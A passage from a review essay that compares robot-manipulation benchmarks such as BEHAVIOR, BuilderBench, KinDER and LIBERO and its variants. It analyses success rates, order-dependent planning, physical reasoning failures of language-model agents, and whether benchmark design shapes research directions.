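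Following a required order was also a problem in the tasks that had one. In only 2.5% of failed episodes across all ten systems, the robot completed every placement but broke a rule about order or about which objects to leave alone. In the ordered tasks, the share was 32.3%.

*LADDER* concludes that physical execution is the main bottleneck. This is well supported for its own tasks, but those tasks require very little planning. Unless the robot has to move everything except certain objects, the instruction names each object and its destination, so a model can nearly copy the plan from it. The benchmark is also limited to picking up objects and placing them on a table, with no doors, drawers or pushing tasks. Its designers kept objects from blocking one another, so a model that plans these tasks well might still fail to notice when one object has to move before another.

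### Full chores in simulated houses

BEHAVIOR-1K covers a much wider range of work, with 1,000 everyday activities and more than 10,000 objects in 50 simulated environments, including houses, gardens, restaurants and offices. In Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, Ruohan Zhang, who co-led the project, calls making pizza "one of the easier tasks". The annual BEHAVIOR Challenge uses a selection of these activities. The robot may have to move between rooms, use both arms and change the state of objects by wiping, slicing or cooking them.

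Each activity has a formal definition that lists the objects, how the scene starts and what must be true at the end. The goal conditions are success predicates such as "the cup is inside the cabinet". The main score, the *Q-score*, measures partial progress as the share of these conditions that hold when the episode ends. If a goal can be met in more than one way, the score uses the version the robot came closest to completing, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

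The Q-score depends only on the final state. A robot gets no credit for just opening the cabinet, or for a cup that it puts away and later knocks out. The score therefore reflects finished parts of a chore more than steps towards them. A robot that performs nine steps of a ten-step recipe correctly could score zero if the only condition is that the food is cooked.

Episodes in the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) are long even compared with those in *LADDER*, whose longest time limit is five and a half minutes. The challenge allows one second of accounted running time per control step, and about 10.85 hours for its longest task. That implies a limit of about 39,000 control steps, or nearly 22 minutes of simulated time.

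### From a Q-score of 0.26 to 0.68

The second contest was larger than the first, and its scores were much higher. The table gives results on hidden versions of the tasks, which contestants could not practise on.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Different houses | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean length of a demonstration | 397 seconds | 352 seconds |
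| Time limit, relative to the mean demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Hidden versions per task | 10 | 20 |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's full successes | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Runner-up's Q-score | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| Runner-up's full successes | 11.4% | 41.2% |

A small independent team, the Robot Learning Collective, won in 2025. The North Star won in 2026; a Huawei team of the same name had come fourth the year before, with a Q-score of 0.120. The leaderboard lists the winning 2026 method as hierarchical and based on recursive self-improvement, in which a system takes part in improving itself. The runner-up, built by He et al., used neither self-improvement nor any closed model. It started from Cosmos 3, a network that predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions.

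The rise from 0.260 to 0.683 is not a sound measure of a year's progress, because the tasks and rules changed. Half of the 2026 tasks were new, some took place in new houses, and the demonstrations were shorter on average. If the new tasks were easier, the average score would rise without any improvement in the robots. The tighter time limit tends to lower scores, because a slow robot that would have finished in 2025 could run out of time in 2026. Nobody has published results for both winners under the same rules.

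The 50 original tasks allow a better comparison. On their public versions, the system built by He and colleagues had a Q-score of 0.588, against 0.261 for the 2025 winner, even though it had less time. It scored 0.639 on the 50 new tasks, so these were a little easier for it, but not by enough to explain the rise. The training data and simulator version also differed, but the comparison is still good evidence that scores on similar chores roughly doubled within a year.

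Public scores may be inflated because teams can adjust their systems to the versions they practise on. The runner-up scored almost the same on the public and hidden versions, at 0.613 and 0.615. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a public Q-score of 0.641 for its A²-MEAS system, but a contest entry under the same method name scored 0.498 on the hidden versions. The difference could come from overfitting to the public versions, changes made after the submission, or both.

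Failed episodes usually contained some useful work. The two averages imply that the runner-up's failed episodes met about 35% of their goal conditions, compared with 16% for the 2025 winner's. So the newer system finishes more chores and gets further on those it doesn't finish.

Unreliability accounts for many of the remaining failures. He et al. collected the best result for each public version of a task from all their earlier evaluations, and 79.5% of the versions had at least one full success. A single run of a fixed system succeeded on only about 41%. The higher figure shows that many of the failures were on versions that some configuration of the system had already completed at least once. It doesn't measure how well a robot would do in a home, and the contest bans combining results in this way.

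### When two stages look the same

A robot standing empty-handed in front of a closed fridge may be about to fetch the milk or may have just put it back. If the camera image is the same in both cases, a policy that uses only the current image must respond the same way in both.

Training on more demonstrations does not solve this problem. If the demonstrations show a person opening the fridge from this position half the time and walking away the other half, the policy can at best learn to do each half the time. It therefore makes the right choice on both occasions in only one episode out of four. Such a task is called non-Markovian, meaning that the present observation does not contain everything needed to choose the next action.

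*LADDER* reports the same difficulty in tabletop tasks. In one type of task, the robot moves a spoon from a cloth to a pot and back, sometimes several times. The spoon is in the same place at different stages, so the image alone cannot show whether the task is finished. Systems that used a trained policy succeeded in fewer than 5% of these episodes, even with perfect checks, while GPT-Policy succeeded in 43.5%. Length also contributes to the failures, since most of the tasks have at least six placements.

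In a large house, a robot also has to remember where things are. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Call for Participation* gives the example of a robot that goes from the kitchen to the living room and has to remember where it left something. HomeBody, the humanoid system that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen, stores camera views as it moves. Huh and colleagues describe how, when someone asked for medicine that was out of sight, the robot used the stored views to find it.

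The leading contest entries focused on tracking progress through a task. The 2025 winner added an estimate of the current stage to the policy's input and used hand-written rules for moving between stages, including a rollback rule specific to the task of turning on a radio.

He and colleagues adopted the idea and divided every task into 5 to 15 stages, about one for each 30 seconds of the average demonstration. A task that usually takes six minutes, for example, has 12 stages. They then cut each demonstration into that many equal parts. A stage therefore measures elapsed progress, and its boundary can fall in the middle of a grasp.

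During an episode, the system keeps track of progress in several ways:

- The policy receives the current camera view and two earlier ones, covering the last two seconds.
- One network estimates the stage from the same short history and the identity of the task. A voting rule then steadies its estimates, so that a single misleading image does not send the policy to the wrong stage.
- Another network looks at up to 32 seconds of the robot's movements and eight camera images. It estimates which skill is in progress, such as picking up a cup or opening a door.
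- If the skill is picking, placing, opening or closing, the system switches to a version of the policy with extra training on that skill.

Better stage estimates helped slightly. When the system calculated the stage from a clock, its Q-score was 0.480 and it fully succeeded in 25.2% of episodes, compared with 0.494 and 26.9% when it used the estimating network and the voting rule. This comparison probably understates the value of tracking progress at all, because a clock already gives a fair estimate of progress when the robot works at a normal pace. In a separate check on one task, giving the policy the wrong stage made its predicted actions less accurate, especially near the end.

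Similar views also make tasks hard to tell apart. Seventeen of the contest's tasks start in the same kitchen, so the first image does not show which one the robot should do. He and colleagues sorted the 100 tasks into 17 groups in which no two tasks start in the same room, and trained a separate add-on to the network for each group. This raised the Q-score from 0.434 to 0.494, a larger gain than better stage estimates gave. Some of the gain may come from the additional training, since each add-on received 40,000 more training steps and some extra recordings.

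A²-MEAS keeps a more explicit memory, recording the goal, the movements the robot has made and the camera images that followed. When something goes wrong, a general-purpose model uses this record to propose a correction. On the 100 public tasks, the complete correction system raised the Q-score from 0.604 to 0.641 and the full-success rate from 40.6% to 45.4%.

None of these results shows exactly how much memory contributes. The 2025 winners say in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that they cannot separate the effects of their components, and He and colleagues could run only limited strictly controlled comparisons because they were short of time and computing power. Still, strong systems from both years track progress explicitly despite using different networks, which suggests that tracking helps.

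### Dependent steps or many separate chores?

Some household tasks are long only because they contain many small jobs. A robot that has to put five empty cans from around a house in an open bin can collect them in any order, and if it drops one, it can still earn partial credit for the other four.

Putting five items in a closed fridge adds some order dependence, because the robot has to open the door first and close it last. The task has seven steps, counting those two, and the items can go in any order in between. This means 5!/7!, or one in 42, of the possible orders work. For a single item, such as the tomato in *Embodied First Exam*, one in six works. By this measure, order matters more as the number of items grows, but the rule the robot has to follow stays the same.

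Much of the order in household work is probably this simple. The robot opens a container before using it, gathers ingredients before cooking and picks up a cloth before wiping. Order matters more for slicing and cooking because the robot can't undo them. Even then, the right order is usually common knowledge, and a general-purpose model could easily write it down.

Other dependencies arise only while the robot is working. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot that recovers from a failed grasp but ends up holding the object at an angle that prevents it from placing the object later, even though the list of steps is still correct. Goal conditions do not record these dependencies, so two tasks with identical definitions can differ in how carefully the robot must prepare for the next step.

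An exact figure would require graphs showing which steps must come before others in all 100 tasks, like the task graphs in *Embodied First Exam*. Without them, the most reasonable estimate is that many steps in BEHAVIOR tasks must happen in a certain order, but choosing that order is rarely difficult. Much of the tasks' difficulty comes from finding objects, handling them reliably and remembering what is already done.

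The contest also does little to test whether policies can work out the order of steps themselves. The organisers test systems on the same tasks that the demonstrations show, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge rules keep the goal definitions the same, so a policy can learn from the recordings to open the fridge door first. It may still struggle to carry out the steps or lose track of them halfway through.

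## What happens when objects constrain one another?

A fridge always has to be open before food can go in. Order is harder to get right when it depends on where the objects happen to be, because the robot then has to work it out each time. Researchers mostly study this with blocks. A handful of blocks is enough to make the order matter, and a program can check the result from their positions.

### Easy plans and short plans

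In the blocks world, a planning problem from the early decades of AI research, a hand moves one block at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on it. Suppose one tower has A on X, and another has C on Y and B on C. The goal is to have A on Y in one tower, and B on X and C on B in the other.

A cannot move onto Y until B and C are out of the way, and B cannot move onto X until A is out of the way. At least one block therefore has to wait on the table:

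- If A waits, the plan takes four moves: A to the table, B onto X, C onto B, A onto Y.
- If B and C wait, it takes five.
- If the hand first takes both towers apart, it takes six.

All three plans reach the goal. The last one follows the simple rule mentioned earlier, which always works. To find the shortest plan, a program has to choose which blocks to set aside temporarily so that as few as possible move twice. In larger problems many of these deadlocks overlap, and setting one block aside may resolve several at once. Gupta and Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (1992) that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

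A real robot is more likely to succeed with a shorter plan. If each move succeeds 90% of the time, about the single-placement rate of the best system in *LADDER*, the four-move plan works in 66% of attempts and the six-move plan in 53%. But a robot that rarely drops anything can ignore the hard problem of finding the shortest plan and take everything apart. A poor choice adds only a few moves, because the robot can reverse every move in the blocks world.

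### What physics adds

In the classical problem every tower stands, the hand can reach everything, and it never bumps into a neighbouring block. A physics simulator removes these guarantees:

- **Stability.** A finished structure may stand even though it would fall over halfway through construction. The top of an arch, for example, needs both pillars.
- **Reach.** An object may be too far away to touch without a tool, or a new tower may block the arm's path to it.
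- **Collisions.** The gripper's fingers need room beside a block, so a neighbour placed too early can make the last gap impossible to fill.
- **Temporary supports.** Some structures need a block that holds up another one during construction and then has to move elsewhere.

In the classical blocks world, it is always safe to move a block to its destination once everything below that destination is in its final place. This simple rule fails when physical constraints apply, because the same move can make the structure collapse.

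### Learning an order from random recordings

The Cube, Scene and Puzzle tasks that Park and colleagues designed for OGBench closely resemble the classical problem. In Cube, an arm moves, swaps or restacks up to four blocks. Scene has a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock and unlock the drawer and window. Puzzle is the Lights Out game described earlier, with up to 2^24 button states.

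As in D4RL, a policy learns only from recordings. Here, the recordings are of a scripted program that moves blocks, opens drawers and presses buttons at random. The table shows the best success rate among the six methods that Park and colleagues tested when they released the benchmark. Newer methods may do better.

| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Cube, 1 block | 68% |
| Cube, 2 blocks | 40% |
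| Cube, 3 blocks | 4% |
| Cube, 4 blocks | 0% |
| Scene | 51% |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 buttons (512 states) | 95% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 buttons (65,536 states) | 26% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 buttons (1,048,576 states) | 14% |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. From the smallest puzzle to the 4 × 5 one, the number of states grows 2,048-fold, while the best success rate falls by a factor of about seven. Adding a third block to Cube cuts the success rate by a factor of ten. Accumulated errors explain only part of this drop, since if each block failed independently at the one-block rate, success would still be 31% with three blocks and 21% with four. Many Cube goals also require moving blocks in a particular order, such as moving one aside so that two others can swap places.

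Random recordings show every basic action many times, so a policy does not have to discover how to grasp a cube or press a button. But they contain few purposeful sequences. The policy has to infer that a certain button unlocks the drawer, then combine pressing it with opening the drawer and placing an object, actions shown in other recordings. Plain imitation of the recordings did not exceed 6% on any task in the table.

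The recordings also limit which tasks the benchmark can include, because a program that acts at random would almost never hold up one block with another, add a counterweight and then remove the support. OGBench has no tasks like this, and the robot can undo most of its mistakes. Pressing a button a second time cancels the first press, and the robot can unlock a locked drawer.

### Practising on many structures at once

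In *Blocks Assemble! Learning to Assemble with Large-Scale Structured Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemipour, Freeman and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from scratch, which doesn't depend on recordings, to train a network to build structures from up to 16 magnetic blocks. They designed 165 target structures, or blueprints, and kept 24 out of training. An episode lasts 100 control steps, or ten seconds, and the reward rises as blocks approach their intended positions and form the correct connections.

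The network represents the blocks as points in a graph and the relations between them as links. It trained for a billion steps, which is more than three years of simulated time but took about 48 hours on one GPU and 3,000 CPUs. The table compares training on one blueprint with training on all 141 at once.

| Size of blueprint | Success when trained on it alone | Success when trained on all 141 |
|---|---|---|
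| 6 blocks | 99.6% | 100% |
| 12 blocks | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 16 blocks | 0% | 90.9% |

Training on varied blueprints therefore solved a problem that training on the largest structure alone did not. This is probably because small blueprints teach skills needed for large ones, starting with how to join two blocks. Networks trained on many blueprints also built complex ones they had never seen, while those trained on a single blueprint mostly failed at anything else. Without the graph, training failed even on a single six-block structure.

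In a fifth of the training episodes, the blocks started assembled according to a different blueprint. The network had to learn to take structures apart, and it could then build one structure after another without a reset.

These are strong results on held-out combinations, but the design removes much of the physics. Two virtual grippers move blocks directly, with no arm to get in the way and no need to grasp anything. The network also receives the change in relative position that would align each pair of blocks with the blueprint. Magnets probably also remove most of the need for scaffolds and counterweights, because a joint holds as soon as it forms unless something pulls it apart.

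### Planners and learned policies fail at different tasks

*KinDER*, a 2026 benchmark by Huang, Li and colleagues, is designed to isolate physical reasoning from vision and language. Its 25 environments cover five challenges: spatial relations, moving several objects without grasping them, using tools, fitting objects into tight spaces, and controlling fast movements such as a toss. Some environments are flat, simplified worlds, and others use a simulated mobile robot. Each can generate unlimited new layouts.

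Two environments show how physics can change a plan. In both, the robot has to put an object on a spot that other objects may be blocking. In the first, it has to pick up any obstacles and move them before it fetches the target object. In the second, objects respond to pushes, so the robot can sometimes fetch the target first and use it to push the obstacles aside. The right order depends on how much room there is.

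Huang and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight environments, with 250 episodes for each combination. The table shows results for three of the methods on the six harder environments: a task and motion planner, a language model (GPT-5.2 with worked examples in its prompt), and a VLA trained on about 100 demonstrations per environment.

| Task | Planner | Language model | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button, using a stick if it is out of reach | 99% | 44% | 53% |
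| Put an object on a spot that may be blocked, with pushing allowed | 8% | 7% | 50% |
| Hook an object out from among five obstacles | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| Move a box and two objects onto a table | 46% | 36% | 0% |
| Fit one object into a tight shelf | 100% | 55% | 2% |
| Open a drawer and sweep five objects into it | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The planner does well when its hand-written skills cover everything the robot has to do. It nearly always fails when the robot has to push through clutter, probably because such movements are hard to describe in advance. The VLA has roughly the opposite strengths. No method did well at sweeping objects into a drawer, and the best, an imitation policy without a pretrained robot model, succeeded 14% of the time.

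Each of these tests keeps the number of objects fixed, so the table does not show what happens as constraints accumulate. In a separate test, the planner's success rate fell from 99% with one button to 26% with three, 2% with five and zero with ten. If failures on each button were independent, the rate with ten buttons would have been about 90%. The more likely cause is the search for a complete plan, which also limited TiPToP, the planner in *LADDER*, as tasks grew.

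The VLA performed better with a modest increase in obstacles. It was trained with one obstacle blocking the target spot, and its success rate fell only from 50% to 40% with three. Three is still very few, so this result does not show that learned policies avoid the problem.

### BuilderBench's unstable structures

BuilderBench focuses on structures whose construction is not obvious from the goal. The target positions do not specify how to turn the cubes, what order to place them in, or which to use as temporary supports.

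The simplest example is the T-block, which has one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. The upper cubes meet above the middle of the bottom cube, so the centre of each is half a cube's width from the middle, directly above the bottom cube's edge. Each upper cube therefore only just balances, and the slightest disturbance tips it off.

The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees, so that two of its corners point towards the overhanging cubes. Each corner is half a diagonal from the centre of the base, or about 0.707 (√2/2) cube widths, so the centre of each upper cube now lies about 0.207 cube widths inside the corner. For cubes 4 centimetres wide, the margin is 8 millimetres, enough for each upper cube to stand without the other. The robot has to turn the base before it puts anything on top.

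Another task uses the same rotation to save space. Four cubes have to stand around a central point, one in each compass direction. If their centres are less than one edge length from that point, cubes in the default orientation overlap. Turned by 45 degrees, they fit as long as the distance is at least 0.707 edge lengths. The gripper's fingers still don't have room to lower the last cube into place, so the robot has to nudge it in from the side.

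Other structures depend on counterweights. A cube can stick out over an edge by at most half its width, because its centre of mass has to stay above the support. With a second cube balanced on its inner end, it can stick out by up to three quarters of its width, at which point the two cubes' combined centre of mass is directly above the edge.

The leaning tower needs this idea twice. It has seven cubes in the tower and two more on the floor, and Ghugare and colleagues describe a solution along these lines:

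1. Build the base and stand a cube beside it as a temporary support.
2. Place a second-layer cube that sticks out beyond the base and would fall without the support.
3. Add two cubes as counterweights, and only then take the support away.
4. Build another support, this time two cubes high, and place the third-layer cube that sticks out.
5. Add two more counterweights, then remove the second support and move what is left of it to its final position.

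The cube from the first support ends up in the tower. If the robot swaps the two parts of step 3, the tower falls. The order is also hard to find by following the score, because partial progress counts only cubes in their target positions. Building a support earns nothing, and taking a cube out of a target position to use it elsewhere lowers the score.

In the overhang task, the goal gives positions for three of the five cubes, but the robot needs all five. It has to place the other two where they keep those three from tipping. In another task, the goal is to have two cubes in mid-air, one above the other, with nothing below them. The robot can do this by stacking the cubes on the table, gripping both and lifting them.

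### How the agents did

Reinforcement learning from scratch failed on the more complex tasks with up to four cubes. One of the algorithms used a graph network modelled on the one in *Blocks Assemble!*, so this kind of network is not enough by itself. Magnets, moving blocks directly and practising on many structures may all have contributed to the success in *Blocks Assemble!*.

Ghugare and colleagues also let algorithms explore without a goal before testing them on specific structures. One algorithm, which practises returning to rarely visited states, completed both one-cube tasks and improved somewhat on tasks with two cubes, but had negligible success with three.

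The main tests used GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest models available in March 2026. Each model received a table of positions, orientations and targets instead of images. It could call ready-made actions, such as picking up a cube and placing it at a given position and angle, or control the gripper directly.

Each model ran in two ways. In one, it had a single episode and wrote out its reasoning before every action. In the other, called Reflexion, it had three episodes and carried written lessons from one to the next. The Reflexion agents averaged over 90% on the 23 easy tasks, which need only simple picking and placing.

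Nearly every agent scored zero on the 27 hard tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved two, although the paper's abstract says the agents solved none of the non-trivial tasks, and one passage in the text mentions only one exception.

Ghugare and colleagues ran each agent only once per task because the tests cost money. Even an agent with an average success rate of about 10% would have a 5% chance of failing all 27 tasks. So the results show that these agents were poor at the hard tasks, but not that the tasks were impossible for them, and they can't be used to rank the three models.

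### Is exploration what was missing?

Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach argue in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) that the main bottleneck is exploration, both trying things out with the blocks and considering unfamiliar plans. Their evidence is a close look at how Claude Opus 4.6 handled four of the hard tasks.

The T-block supports them best. Claude noticed that a cube with half its width on the base was barely stable, but thought the gripper had probably nudged it off. It kept putting the cubes in the obvious places and ended up holding one there. After the third episode, it noted "wedging, angling" as possible but unlikely solutions. It had produced about 65,000 tokens over the three episodes and never tried turning the base.

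Weak control cannot explain this failure. The action for placing a cube includes an angle, so three ordinary placements would have built the T-block. Weak control better explains failures on the four-cube packing task, which requires a nudge, and on tall structures. The ready-made actions do not avoid collisions, and Claude attributed the collapse of a leaning staircase to the arm hitting it.

Poor physical prediction explains other mistakes better than a lack of exploration does. In the packing task, Claude repeatedly tried to put a cube where another already stood, although the table listed every position. It also decided that one way of gripping the cubes was inaccurate and never tested this. In the mid-air task, it guessed there was an invisible base, even though cubes had just fallen to the floor there. More experiments would not have helped much if Claude misread the ones it had already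 run.

In an earlier test without a robot, Ghugare and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write plans in words for five BuilderBench tasks, including the T-block and the leaning tower. Neither model produced a correct plan for any task. The models could not have failed through poor control or by running out of attempts. They also had no chance to experiment, but the T-block does not require it, because comparing 0.5 with 0.707 is enough.

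Ghugare and colleagues would count this as a failure to explore "in the space of thoughts," but that definition covers almost any failure to think of the answer. A more precise test would be to give an agent the key idea, such as turning the base. If the agent could then finish the structure, control would not be the problem.

The text interface may also have hurt the agents' performance. Seeing that two cubes will topple, or that a rotated cube would fit, may be much easier from an image. Ghugare and colleagues point out that the agents solved many easy tasks with up to nine cubes, so they could make some sense of coordinates, but easy tasks require only copying the target positions into commands.

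### Later models with more attempts

The published BuilderBench scores come from agents that had only three episodes, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores do not show whether the hard tasks are still unsolved. Related tests suggest that current models would do considerably better, at least with more time.

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes two building tasks for a simulated robot. The agent builds the tallest stable tower it can from 12 assorted pieces in one task, and makes a stack of four blocks stick out as far as possible in the other. The score is the height or overhang divided by the best possible value. The agent sees camera images and can write its own code. It has nine hours and up to 50,000 steps, and each reset restores the same scene.

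GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.3 out of 100 across these two building tasks and three others, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 79.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.3. Astra must have averaged at least 50 on the two building tasks, even if it had perfect scores on the other three. Opus 4.8 averaged at most about 13 on them, and only if it scored zero on the rest.

Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, after the models in the BuilderBench tests, and had the same time limit as Astra, so more attempts alone were not enough for a model of that period. The newer models evidently use their attempts better, but it is unclear from these scores whether they explore more cleverly, predict more accurately or write better control code.

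Two design benchmarks help separate agents' ability to predict physical outcomes from their use of feedback. In one, *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents design LEGO models that must hold together, stay upright and contain no overlapping parts. With tools that check these properties and identify the parts at fault, GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design every time. Without the tools, only 40% of its designs were valid, and GPT-5.6 Luna's share of valid designs fell from 100% to under 1%. The tools also help agents find and connect parts, so the drops do not measure physical prediction alone.

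*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most leading models now design structurally sound objects almost every time, but have more trouble making them work as intended. Neither benchmark requires a robot to build anything. A finished LEGO model can pass BrickBench's stability test even if it would have fallen apart during construction.

Agents still seem to predict poorly when they can't check the relevant property. One of Ma and colleagues' tasks is to design a wheeled base that can carry any of three robot arms. The instructions mention stability but don't describe the tests. Most designs passed the basic structural checks, but every system scored zero for stability at rest, which the benchmark grades using the arm with the worst result.

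The evidence therefore suggests that current models' errors come more from unreliable prediction than from a failure to experiment. The models check their work when they have a way to do so. But experiments can also make the result worse. In a tower-building task in *HexaShell* (2026), an agent had stacked all eight pieces by step 635 of 1,050, but the simulator did not report success. The agent turned one piece and then dismantled the upper part to attempt a tower with three levels. When it stopped at step 1,029, it had 10 points out of 100, the score for the lower layer alone.

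## Does the choice of benchmark shape which capabilities the field develops?

Current policies are bad at working out an order of steps, and a policy can earn a nearly perfect score on the most widely used robot-arm benchmarks without ever doing so. The benchmarks may well have caused this weakness, because researchers improve whatever they measure, but other explanations fit the same two facts.

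### How a benchmark could steer research

The argument goes like this:

1. A paper on a new method needs scores that readers can compare with earlier ones, so researchers test on the suites that everyone else uses.
2. During development, they try many versions of the method on those suites and keep the ones that score higher.
3. They drop components that don't raise the score, and they put less work into abilities that the suites never test.

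Suppose a laboratory gives a policy a memory of which steps it has finished. The best models already average above 98% on LIBERO, so the memory could add less than two points there, and it would make the policy slower and harder to train. The laboratory would probably drop the memory, even though a robot needs one to tidy a house.

Researchers also tune their methods on benchmarks that give quick results, and LIBERO runs far faster than BEHAVIOR. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because getting a good signal takes so long once models do fairly well. A team that cares about long chores may therefore still base most of its design choices on short tasks.

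Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's reliability directly influences which directions researchers pursue. They do not test this claim, but infer it from how many papers use the suite.

Existing capabilities could also shape benchmarks, with designers choosing short tasks because current methods can partly do them. 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a new evaluation system for robots and other physical AI, describes existing benchmarks as mostly following technical research. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the institute behind the system, hopes evaluation will instead push the industry towards doing useful work.

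A third possibility is that the same obstacles held back both the tests and the methods. Exploration is hard and demonstrations are expensive to collect, whatever the benchmarks contain. Long tasks have been available for years. Franka Kitchen had four subgoals in 2019, and FurnitureBench had up to 17 phases in 2023, but neither led to many policies that could handle long tasks.

If benchmarks shape research, changing only the benchmark should change what researchers build. That experiment is hard to run on a whole field, so the evidence is indirect.

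### Small changes to LIBERO

The standard LIBERO test differs from training only in slightly shifted starting positions. LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes, one at a time or in combination:

- **Objects:** a different colour, texture or size.
- **Positions:** the objects start somewhere else.
- **Instruction:** the same request in other words.
- **Task:** a different target object or action, put together from things the model saw in training.
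- **Surroundings:** a different background or different lighting.

Zhou and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test nearly always failed when the positions or the task changed. In the group of tasks that vary the goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded with new positions, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

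Individual episodes suggest why. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the model grasped the soup anyway. When they removed the bottle, the model closed the gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. It moved in almost the same way when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

One of these tests bears directly on longer tasks. A model could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when asked to do either one, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. This is about the smallest held-out combination possible, and the failure resembles the collapse in *LADDER* when policies received instructions with two placements.

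The paper is less clear about rewording. In the introduction, Zhou and colleagues call the models severely sensitive to paraphrases, but in the results they report apparent stability and attribute it to overfitting. The second description fits better with the finding that nonsense instructions have little effect on the models.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change separately. The models' success rates averaged 91% on the original tasks, and the table shows how many percentage points they fell under the changes.

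| What changed | Mean loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and field of view | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The original LIBERO hardly tests any of these changes, but not all of them caused large losses. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used model, lost only 5 points with new backgrounds but 60 with a new starting pose. Some abilities evidently come from a model's pretraining or equipment, even when the benchmark doesn't test them. For example, models with a wrist camera performed much better under changes in lighting, because the close-up view stays about the same.

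The small loss from rewording instructions does not show that a model follows them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT still performed about as well on the tasks that vary the object, and its success fell significantly only on the longer tasks. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

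Instruction following is the most convincing example of an ability that a test can fail to reward. If the objects on the table already reveal the task, a policy can score just as well without using the instruction. A designer could fix this by giving several different instructions for each scene, which would require no extra simulation.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole path from sensor to motor. It applies 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each, including blocked cameras, distracting instructions, wrong readings of the robot's own position and delayed commands. It tests seven models, each on 13,200 disturbed episodes and 200 normal ones.

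The seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal episodes and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average. The effects of other disturbances varied widely by model. An instruction with distracting content cut two models' success to almost zero, even at its weakest strength, while the other five kept 60% or more of their normal success rate.

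The ranking of the models changed too. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.0% of normal episodes and CogACT in 94.0%, a difference of two episodes out of 200. With disturbances, CogACT led 58.3% to 49.7%. A laboratory that chose between the two designs by their LIBERO scores would have picked the less robust one, and later work would have built on it. Many small decisions like this, based on benchmark scores, could lead a field to neglect robustness even if nobody intended to.

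None of these three papers shows that the choice of benchmark has shaped which capabilities the field develops. A policy that learns from 50 demonstrations of each task, all with nearly the same layout, will rely on that layout whatever its designers wanted. The results show that LIBERO scores are a poor measure of robustness, which is necessary for the argument but not sufficient.

Two harder tests, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, came out in 2025. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the three models cited to 2026 publications kept an average of 58% of their normal success rate under disturbance, against 57% for the four older ones. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the newer ones may have been nearly finished when the new tests came out. Still, publishing harder tests does not seem to have been enough to make new models more robust. Researchers also have to use such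 tests, and most papers still don't.

### A contest's rules and its entries

Researchers rarely say that they left something out because of a benchmark, but the runners-up in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, He and colleagues, did. They write that to meet the contest's minimum of one inference per second, they avoided agentic methods, in which a general-purpose model plans, calls tools and checks the results as it goes. Their system averaged more than two inferences a second while serving 100 simulated robots at once.

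The rule may have discouraged an approach that works about as well. He and colleagues cite a system in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot and fully completed 37 of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Their own system fully succeeded in 40.9% of episodes on the public versions. The four-point gap could easily be due to chance, since the GPT-6 Astra system made only 100 attempts.

But the rule didn't necessarily exclude such systems. At the permitted one second of running time per control step, an episode with the average time limit, about 15,800 steps, could take 4.4 hours, 30 times slower than real time. A model that sends five seconds of movement in each reply could think for two and a half minutes before each one. He and colleagues say they also avoided recursive self-improvement because of the rule, but the winning entry relied on it, and a system can do much of its self-improvement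 before the test begins. Limited hardware probably constrained the runners-up as much as the rule did.

The contest is better evidence that benchmarks can steer research in the other direction, towards an ability that short benchmarks neglect. Both the 2025 winners and He and colleagues added a component that tracks progress through a chore. Neither team would have had much reason to build one for a LIBERO task with one or two placements.

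Even so, the contest may have attracted teams that already wanted to work on long chores. It also supplied 20,000 demonstrations, which may have mattered more than the scoring. To separate their effects, someone would have to release a similar dataset without a contest and see whether researchers made the same progress.

### Strong results from outside robotics

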